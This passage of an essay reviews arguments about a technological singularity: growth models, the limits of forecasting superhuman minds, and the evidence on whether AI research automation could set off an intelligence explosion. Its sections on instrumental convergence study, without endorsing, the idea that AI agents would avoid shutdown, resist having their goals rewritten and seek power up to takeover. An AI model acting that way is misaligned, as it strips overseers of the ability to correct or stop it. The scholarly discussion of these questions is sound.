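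Roodman uses a simple example to show why standard economics allows such explosions. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills yields twice the output, and twice the technology doubles that again, so output is now 4. In the next generation investment is also four times larger, which adds 4 units to each stock. Each stock grows from 2 units to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output grows 49-fold.

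Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids infinite growth at a finite date by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy spends on research. Growth then settles at a constant rate. As Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, this matches the recent record of rich countries, whose income per person has grown steadily for 150 years. Davidson thinks falling birth rates can explain why growth became steady after ten thousand years of acceleration, since richer societies stopped turning their output into more researchers and workers. AI that did the work of researchers might restore this feedback from output to research, depending on the returns to AI research.

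The dates from all these fits deserve little trust. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolated the same kind of curve from different periods of history. The curve reaches infinity between 1700 and 2000 when fitted to growth from the year 0 to 500, around 2100 when fitted to growth from 500 to 1000, and in the later twentieth century when fitted to growth from 1300 to 1950. A margin of error of a few years measures how well one curve fits one set of estimates and doesn't account for the chance that the curve is the wrong one.

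### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asks what an economy would look like on its way to a singularity, which he defines as growth above 20% a year. He notes that cheap computing cannot by itself transform an economy that also needs labour, energy and materials, so the outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace those inputs. If they are poor substitutes, the scarce inputs hold growth back however cheap computing becomes. Growth accelerates if they are good enough substitutes, because production then relies more and more on the input that is improving fastest. In his simulation, where computing capital improves by 10% a year and substitutes fairly easily for labour, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

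In Nordhaus's equation, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so output becomes enormous but remains finite on every date. Strictly speaking, this is not a finite-time singularity.

He then ran six tests on American data. Productivity growth was not rising. It had peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. The stock of capital was not growing faster than output, and he found no sign that poor measurement was hiding a boom. The evidence on how easily capital replaces labour was ambiguous. The other two tests were positive. Capital's share of national income was rising by almost half a percentage point a year, and information capital, mainly software and other intellectual property, made up a growing part of all capital. If these trends continued, capital's share of income would reach the level where his simulation takes off around 2100, while information capital's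 share of all capital would take more than a century to reach it.

Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, but the data behind these results end around 2015, before the current generation of AI. He also extended the trends at their past pace, although growth in his own model speeds up as it approaches the threshold. A singularity could therefore arrive sooner than his dates suggest. The tests are good evidence that no economic takeoff was under way in the United States by 2015, but weaker evidence about whether one will occur by 2100.

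### What the infinite value shows

Neither a population nor a year's output can be infinite, so an equation that gives an infinite value on some date must fail before that date, whatever the data. This does not establish how it will fail. It may fail long before the date, as von Foerster's did. Roodman notes that inventions take time to spread, and that even a short delay makes the value huge rather than infinite. When he included natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output in his model rose sharply and then collapsed.

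Roodman also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret a singularity in a model as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. World population growth did change regime, but gradually, as birth rates fell over decades.

The equation gives no value for 14 November 2026, but demographers who count births and deaths easily predicted, years ahead, that the world would hold a little over eight billion people that day. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. That projection may turn out wrong, but the singularity in the old formula is not evidence against it. Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee life after the singularity depends on the arrival of minds greater than ours, and it would be just as strong if growth were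 only exponential.

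## Whether prediction fails beyond superhuman intelligence

Vinge came to the unpredictability claim through a story he couldn't write. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence, and the obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. When Vinge tried something similar, *Analog*'s editor, John Campbell, rejected it in a letter that said "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's recollection that he had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and fallen over an abyss. He decided that every writer who imagines minds greater than ours has this problem, because extrapolation breaks down for such minds.

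### The case that nobody can see past it

Vinge's 1993 essay extended the lesson from fiction to forecasting. Forecasters rely on models of what people want, how quickly they invent things and how they treat one another. These models work, to the extent that they do, because the people who make the future resemble those who made the past. Once superhuman minds make the important decisions, the models no longer describe the decision-makers. Vinge therefore called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded", and said that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

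Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, and offered the rise of humankind as one. A chimpanzee that understood other chimpanzees perfectly still could not have foreseen farming, money or zoos, even though zoos now determine how some chimpanzees live. Vinge thought the new era would differ from our past as much as we differ from the lower animals.

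Vinge also gave a reason to expect a difference in kind. Superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. Most of what we know about human affairs assumes separate people who stay the same over time. A contract, for example, makes little sense if the person who signed it has since merged with the other party. Vinge thought that even good and evil, as usually understood, depend on "isolated, immutable minds". Yet he made a small prediction about the world after the singularity when he said he expected some notions of ethics to survive, perhaps with rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of their connection.

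### Popper's argument, which needs no singularity

The philosopher of science Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion without assuming superhuman intelligence. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks "historicism", the belief, which he saw in Marxism, that history follows fixed laws towards a knowable end. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

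Knowledge clearly influences history. Someone in 1930 who wanted to forecast how a war between the United States and Japan would end needed to know about nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin did not discover until December 1938. Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If you could describe a future discovery completely, you would already have made it. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper found this argument convincing but accepted that it was not a logical proof. In 1982 he published a proof meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

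Popper's argument that no one can predict their own future discoveries does not depend on superintelligence. People were making unforeseen discoveries in 1600 and in 1957, so the argument cannot show that prediction starts to fail on some particular date. It does suggest that history becomes harder to predict as it depends more on new knowledge and as that knowledge arrives faster. If a superintelligence made a century's worth of discoveries in a year, forecasting one year ahead might become about as hard as forecasting a century ahead is now. That would be a large change, but one of degree. The superintelligence would have the same trouble, since it could not foresee its own discoveries either.

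Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper's claim that nobody can have future knowledge now is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but that doesn't show that any such knowledge exists. Similarly, telling students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article also mentions, without relying on the example, that some people in the early twentieth century foresaw television in outline though they didn't know how to build a set.

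The objection is right about the logic. But Mises Wire concedes that people a hundred years from now will probably know a great deal that nobody expects, and that alone makes forecasting difficult. Popper's conclusion is easier to defend as a well-supported generalisation about the past than as a theorem.

Popper thought some kinds of prediction were possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions, which say that if one thing happens another will follow, from unconditional prophecies, which say that something will happen. Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, unlike human society. Popper also warned against mistaking a trend for a law, because a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, as the trend in world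 population's growth rate did after 1968.

His distinction between prophecy and conditional prediction is useful for thinking about the singularity. "The world of 2100 will contain no poverty" is a prophecy, while "A superintelligence that wants to end poverty, and that nobody can stop, will end it" is a conditional prediction that someone can defend without knowing how the machine would do it. Most of the good replies to Vinge are conditional predictions.

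### A wall or a fog

Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that anyone who believed that nothing after the singularity could be predicted would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't tell which present actions would help. This belief could be discouraging and still be true, but it creates a problem for anyone who holds it and also gives advice. Vinge's remark that people are free to choose the starting conditions is useful only if they know at least a little about which conditions lead to which results.

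Bostrom's more ambitious reply was that people may be able to predict a superintelligence from its values. People will build the first superintelligence, or turn into it, so they should be able to influence what it values. It will also have the technology to make the world match those values. A forecaster should therefore ask what the most influential people will value when they create it, and Bostrom expected the list of plausible answers to be fairly short. Each answer defines an end state that contains as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence values. Once the world starts towards one of these end states, it keeps going until it arrives. He called this the "track hypothesis".

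Knowing which value would win would tell a forecaster something important, but not everything. If the value were pleasure, the forecaster would know that the universe was filling up with pleasure and not with monuments. But nobody knows what arrangement of matter holds the most pleasure, or can imagine what it would be like to live in such a universe. Bostrom granted both points, and thought that in this sense we might understand its inhabitants no better than goldfish understand us.

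The weak point is the assumption that the builders succeed. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would get unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake. His example was a machine that turned as much of the universe as possible into park benches, and he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He later became much more worried. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes his 2014 description of existential catastrophe as "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. If serious mistakes are normal, the list of tracks becomes very long and includes outcomes nobody intended, so the builders' values reveal little about which track the world will take.

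Bostrom also made one forecast that does not depend on knowing a superintelligence's values. He expected it to spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because matter and energy are useful whether the goal is to produce pleasure, monuments or park benches.

Hanson argued that the comparison with animals wrongly assumes that minds form a single ranking, with each creature unable to understand those well above it. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language and can reason about things far outside their experience, including other kinds of mind. His example was quantum computers, which researchers had come to understand quite well after only a few years of serious work. A group can also understand and manage systems too complicated for any one member. Hanson saw no sharp limit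 to prediction, and wrote that our vision "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

Hanson was probably right that intelligence does not come in levels that each fail to understand the one above, as Vinge's comparison requires. He saw little reason to think that new concepts of mind "could not be explained to us". But understanding an idea is different from predicting it. Isaac Newton could presumably have learned quantum mechanics from a patient teacher, but he had no chance of predicting it in 1700. Similarly, someone making a forecast before the singularity has nobody to explain the new concepts to them.

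Speed and memory also affect whether a human could understand a superhuman mind. Another commentator in 1998 compared the gap between the two to that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. Both computers are general-purpose machines, and the commentator concluded that a broad-minded human could in time understand whatever a superhuman mind understood. But the larger machine has about four thousand times the memory, and the smaller one could not run the larger one's programs in any useful time.

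Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, thought people were using too strict a standard for prediction. An event is predictable to some extent whenever we have grounds for giving different probabilities to different outcomes. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain who would win, but anyone who read the polls could say that Bill Clinton would very probably beat Bob Dole. By that standard, the claim that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unpredictable is hard to believe, since it would require every imaginable future to be equally likely. Nielsen also doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily dominate the parts of life that people care about. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant form of life, and they mostly need different things. If machines filled a niche that people had never occupied, people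 would stay about as predictable as they are now.

His best examples were limits that apply to any mind. Physicists have strong reasons to think that no signal travels faster than light. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can classify every topological space. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So even without new experiments, we can keep discovering things a superintelligence won't be able to do.

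Nielsen also mentioned "succinct circuit value", the problem of working out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can always do this efficiently. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, which nobody has proved, though few experts doubt it. If the number of steps doubles with each added symbol, a description of 300 symbols takes about 10^90 steps, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

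In pinball, a more familiar example, AI Impacts calculated that a small uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk on the table. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom has grown as large as a disk. Measuring the ball's position five times more precisely would let us predict only one more bounce, so a superintelligence would predict the ball's path hardly better than we do.

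Physical limits still leave much about the future unknown. The speed of light, for example, limits how fast a superintelligence can send a message but doesn't determine the message's content. Nielsen called such limits "arguably not so interesting" and was unsure whether anyone could say much about how politics or the economy would develop.

### Knowing who will win

Predicting a mind's actions is different from predicting their results, but Vinge treats them as one task when he describes the singularity as a wall that blocks prediction. Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being able to predict the results much better than the actions.

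The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, shows how large the difference can be. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If D is the gap between two ratings, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Two chess players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/11, or about 0.09, and at 800 points it is 1/101, or about 0.01. At 1,600 points, roughly the gap between a world champion and a modest club player, it is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, which amounts to one win or two draws in ten thousand games. Players so far apart rarely play recorded games, so the exact figure is an extrapolation, but the champion would almost certainly win any given game.

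Suppose the club player has a 50% chance of guessing each of the champion's moves, which would be impressive. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right is one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. The club player can therefore be more than 99.9% sure of losing while having almost no chance of predicting the full sequence of moves.

As a chess program gets stronger, we become surer that it will win but less sure which moves it will make. As the event-horizon school argues, only someone who played as well as Deep Blue could foresee its moves. Its programmers gave up that ability when they built a program that played better than they did, but they still knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to an AI that designs its own successor, since the AI must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor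 will do.

Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show that the forecast of a win doesn't come from the forecasts of individual moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to your probabilities. On any single turn, you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that it has seen something you missed, and you expect to lose sooner. When RandomBlue makes the same move, you assume it has blundered. You know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to winning, and no list of probabilities for its next move includes that knowledge.

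This seems to me the most useful reply to the strong claim that nobody can know anything about superhuman minds, but chess is a favourable case for prediction. Everyone knows a chess program's goal, the rules limit what it can do, and thousands of past games show how good it is. A new superintelligence would have no such record, and its goal might be unknown. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice who cannot imagine everything a program might do on the board still knows that it won't knock the board over. Nobody could be as sure of what a superintelligence wouldn't do in the wider world.

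A player's strength also matters less when the position is already decided. A beginner who has learned to checkmate a lone king with a king and queen can do it against the world champion. A superintelligence without money, machinery or human helpers might also fail to get what it wanted, so a forecast that it would succeed needs to account for the resources it starts with.

### Aims that almost any superintelligence might share

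Someone who knows nothing about a superintelligence's final goal might still be able to predict some of the steps it would take toward it. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables in it. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the power for.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general claim, now known as instrumental convergence, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates, which include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, and gaining resources, information and intelligence. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as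 possible will make none after someone switches it off, and fewer if someone changes its goal. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to cure malaria. If the claim is true, it refutes the strong version of unpredictability, because it is a prediction about nearly every superintelligence anyone could build.

Tarsney proves a limited version. His agents always choose the option with the highest expected value given their goals, and he represents our ignorance of those goals by assigning them at random, without favouring any outcome. Suppose one door leads only to outcome A and another leads to a choice between A and B. Leaving exact ties aside, half the agents prefer B and take the second door. The other half prefer A, which they can get through either door, so they choose a door at random. Three quarters of the agents therefore take the second door, which gives them more power,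 meaning that they could bring about more outcomes. Almost every agent takes an option that improves its prospects in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly does, and will even accept a small risk to get it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney shows that no measure of power that ignores an agent's goals can rank every pair of options. When two options can't be ranked this way, someone who doesn't know the agent's goals can't tell which it will take. He thinks the prediction that agents will seek power is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much power could bring about nearly anything, so it would give up very little by taking it. An AI about to become a singleton would be in that situation.

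The critics mostly accept that power is useful but deny that its usefulness determines what an agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An agent might also want some power, but far less than it would need to permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which compete for power but don't usually try to wipe out every rival.

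Thorstad also criticises the mathematics behind some of the stronger claims, in particular a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version of their reasoning, a machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which lets it choose among a hundred. If each of the 101 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it prefers to carry on is 100/101, or about 99%. Thorstad replies by adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 10,000 states, the same arithmetic gives a 99% chance that the machine enters it and stays there forever.

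If that result were right, it would be easy to make dangerous machines safe. More plausibly, a sophisticated machine would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same. But then we can infer little about the machine's preferences from the number of states, and the argument about shutdown fails for the same reason. I think Thorstad is right about this. However, Dreamland does not affect Tarsney's result about options that are better in every direction, because that result does not depend on counting outcomes. Nor does it affect the observation that a machine with a goal in the outside world can seldom achieve it while switched off.

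Thorstad is less persuasive when he argues from how well language models understand people. He told GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a model can identify a bad plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do with the means to act.

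Researchers also disagree about whether a superintelligence would keep its goals, which matters for Bostrom's tracks as well. Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance, but these biases don't guarantee how an agent will act. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Someone who gives up the ambition to be a doctor no longer has a reason to study anatomy, so they can stop without neglecting the means to any goal they still have. The argument seems correct for an agent that simply changes its mind, but it is less convincing for a paperclip machine that learns on Monday that engineers will rewrite its goal on Tuesday. On Monday the machine still wants paperclips, and stopping the engineers would produce more of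 them.

### How far each kind of prediction reaches

Predicting how a superintelligence would treat a particular person is more like predicting a chess player's next move than predicting the result of the game. The forecaster needs to know the machine's final goal, the means it would judge best, and what information it has about the person. Two superintelligences with the same goal might treat the same person in opposite ways because one had found a better plan. The forecaster could easily miss that plan too, since the machine is better at finding plans.

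Some of a superhuman machine's behaviour could still be predictable. If its builders had given it a rule against harming anyone, and had good evidence that the rule would hold, they could predict that it would not harm a given person. Arbital also notes that a superhuman mind may be predictable in a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best play. A superintelligence would play noughts and crosses much as a careful child does. Predicting a policy in this way requires showing that no cleverer option exists, which is rarely possible outside a game.

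| What someone might predict | Example | What the prediction depends on | How strong the case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | It cannot signal faster than light or forecast a pinball much beyond 12 bounces | Current physics and mathematics being right | Strong, though the limits exclude few of the futures people care about |
| Broad outcomes | It gets what it aims at | A known goal, a large advantage and a starting position that lets it act | Strong if all three hold, and uncertain if any is missing |
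| Instrumental aims | It avoids shutdown and gathers resources | An agent that pursues its goals consistently and has no competing values strong enough to restrain it | Moderate for some tendency of this kind; weak for a drive to disempower humanity, but stronger if near-absolute power is within reach |
| Final values | It wants what its builders wanted it to want | Builders who succeed, and values that stay put | Moderate if the builders can check the values, and weak if they cannot |
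| Particular policies toward particular people | It rewards or harms the members of one group | Its final values, its choice of means and what it knows about those people | Weak, unless the policy follows directly from a goal that people have checked |

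## The argument for an intelligence explosion, and the objections

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few sentences of his 1965 paper, and he left some steps for the reader to fill in. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine will be better at designing machines than any person is.
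4. Since people designed it, it will be able to design a machine better than itself.
5. The same will be true of the next machine, and of the one after that.

Chalmers spelled out the fourth step. Humans designed the first such machine, so a designer that can beat the best human work can design a better machine. The fifth step is weaker because humans did not design the second machine. The same reasoning applies only if a more intelligent machine is always a better designer than its maker was. The argument also doesn't establish how large the improvements would be or how quickly they would follow one another, so each machine could be better than the last even if overall progress was slow.

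### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

In 2010, Chalmers restated the argument with three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse, which makes it a demanding kind of superintelligence. His premises are:

- There will be AI before long.
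- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his version is much more cautious than Vinge's. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether the machines are conscious.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. They can usually improve a learning program they have written, but copying a human brain into a computer gives them a human mind, and a more exact copy is no cleverer. Chalmers thought copied brains would still help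 researchers find a method they could improve.

Chalmers attached the phrase "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban, or an AI+ that sees no advantage in building its own replacement. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation, or active prevention, was the most likely thing to stop an explosion. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

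He did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a "defeater", since the conclusion would then be almost empty. If each improvement turned out to be smaller than the last, for example, that would show that the third premise was false, rather than count as a defeater.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

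Faster hardware would shorten the wait in the first case. At two years a generation, 49 generations take 98 years. If each machine is twice as fast as its maker, all 49 generations take less than four years. But the machine that designed the last one would have to run about 280 trillion times as fast as the first designer, and Chalmers accepted that physics limits such a process.

Chalmers gave little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observed that Alan Turing's design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. He adds that some of Turing's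 contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies are fair, but the second weakens Chalmers's argument less, because he also gave a version that does not mention intelligence. It needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about, such as doing science. Chalmers regarded the strength of that link as an open question.

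### Measuring the returns to research

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) use data to try to settle whether the gains from each round of improvement shrink. They imagine that AI systems have taken over all AI research. In the software-only case, the stock of computer chips stays the same, so progress has to come from better algorithms, training data and code. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, and these improve the software again.

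The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to a working day, so this is equivalent to about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

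A workforce of that size does not guarantee an acceleration, because the remaining problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. The returns to research, r, measure which effect is stronger. If software efficiency doubles once each time cumulative research effort doubles, r is 1. If efficiency more than doubles, r is above 1.

Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the AI workforce, so research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, the research needed grows by a factor of 1.78 and the workforce by a factor of 2, so each doubling takes 89% as long as the last.

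If the first doubling takes 12 months and r never changes, the results are as follows. A thousandfold gain is ten doublings.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling (months) | Thousandfold gain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 41 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 | 75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 57 | 295 |

If r stays above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total (about 110 months at r = 1.2), so this equation also reaches infinity at a finite date. Physical limits must bring r below 1 before then. When r is below 1, progress slows but does not stop. At r = 0.8, software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in under 25 years. This slowdown is much less severe than in Chalmers's halving series, where the total gain levels off at about 21%.

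Eth and Davidson concluded from the historical record of algorithmic improvements that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Both also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which relies on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three branches of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2). Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

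The central values may also be wrong. Researchers made the historical improvements while their computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the added computing power. In that case, the true r would be lower when computing power is held fixed. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. On the other hand, r could be higher because of other gaps in the data. For instance, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, such as giving it better tools.

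Chan and colleagues calculate that, at these central values, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and make each doubling 76% as long as the last. For the same r, the formula above gives 82%. The figures differ because they assume that doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by about 2.6. That is hard to believe because, as they point out, researchers often duplicate each other's work. If twice as many researchers only doubled the pace, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, which would still be very fast.

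### Growth rates and slow institutions

Hanson objected in 1998 that a gain in intelligence does not by itself raise the growth rate. If engineers become cleverer, or computers faster, some kinds of work become cheaper. World output then jumps once and goes on growing at its old rate. He pointed out that average scores on intelligence tests rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers also made chip designers much more capable for decades, but the designers' task became harder too, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did not speed up.

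Under the r model, Hanson is right about a gain that happens once. If a laboratory doubled its research staff and then stopped hiring, progress would speed up at first and slow again as the problems got harder. In the loop, however, every improvement enlarges the workforce again. People with higher test scores could not redesign their children's brains, and chip designers with better computers still did most of the designing themselves. Hanson's examples are therefore good evidence that AI tools that only help human researchers will not cause an explosion, but weaker evidence about AI that replaces the researchers.

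Hanson accepted that growth may speed up as the world economy gets larger. But he wrote that this had been happening for millennia, so it gave no reason to expect anything faster than the historical trend. However, that trend depended on births, and a child takes about twenty years to become a researcher, while a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has a free chip.

Max More, a philosopher and one of the founders of the Extropian movement, made a different objection in the same 1998 debate. He had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" and did not think the AI would transform the world within weeks. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, equipment and other people's cooperation, and would have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. He wrote that businesses had used computers for decades before they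 reorganised enough for the benefits to show up in productivity.

More's objection is strongest against the claim that an intelligence explosion would quickly change everything else. Chan and colleagues largely accept it, writing that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much because experiments, supply chains and regulators take time. The objection is weaker against the loop itself, because a company can improve software on its own computers without any changes by hospitals, builders or legislatures. More also thought that a few fast minds would make little difference, but that millions working together could bring impressively swift improvements. If the estimate of 20 million researchers is anywhere near right, the loop would start with millions of such minds.

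Some delays inside the company would remain. Training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more, and AI researchers would have to wait for the result however quickly they work. Developers can keep improving an already trained model, and more efficient training would shorten the wait, but nobody knows how much either method could speed up progress.

### Ideas that get harder to find

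The best-known evidence on diminishing returns is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. As Thorstad reports, they found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so Moore's law continued only because companies put about eighteen times as much research into each doubling. Thorstad also reports that a billion dollars of medical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

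He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked: the easiest discoveries are made first, and those that remain are harder. An AI that takes over the research faces the same remaining discoveries, so it cannot escape the problem through greater skill alone.

But falling productivity does not show that r is below 1, because r already includes its effect. For example, from 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so r was roughly 5. Ideas were getting much harder to find, but the returns were still high enough for an explosion if chips had been able to do the research.

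That figure makes the case for an explosion look stronger than it is. Bloom and his colleagues measured research effort by spending, which includes laboratories and equipment as well as people, and r is lower when only the labour grows. Still, those who deny that an explosion is possible have to show that the difficulty of finding new ideas in AI rises faster than the AI workforce grows, not just that ideas get harder to find.

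### When something else runs short

The chip example also raises the problem of inputs other than researchers. If AI researchers multiply while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has less computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how well extra thinking can make up for this shortage, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely replace computing power with careful thought, for instance by choosing better experiments. If σ is below 1, the shortage limits what researchers can do, however many there are.

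Suppose thinking and computing power count equally in research, and a laboratory gets a thousand times as much thinking but no more computing power. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58, research output rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, output not quite doubles, and no amount of extra thinking could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so they looked at how far the companies changed their mix of the two. Their two estimates are incompatible. σ came out at 2.58 when they counted raw computing power. They then counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments had become more expensive as the models grew, and σ came out at −0.10.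 Their theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Their two estimates of σ therefore lead to nearly opposite conclusions.

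The data cannot show which estimate is right. The study has 27 observations, one for each company and year. For all of them, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments a company can run is also constant. The data therefore contain no variation in the quantity that is supposed to be scarce.

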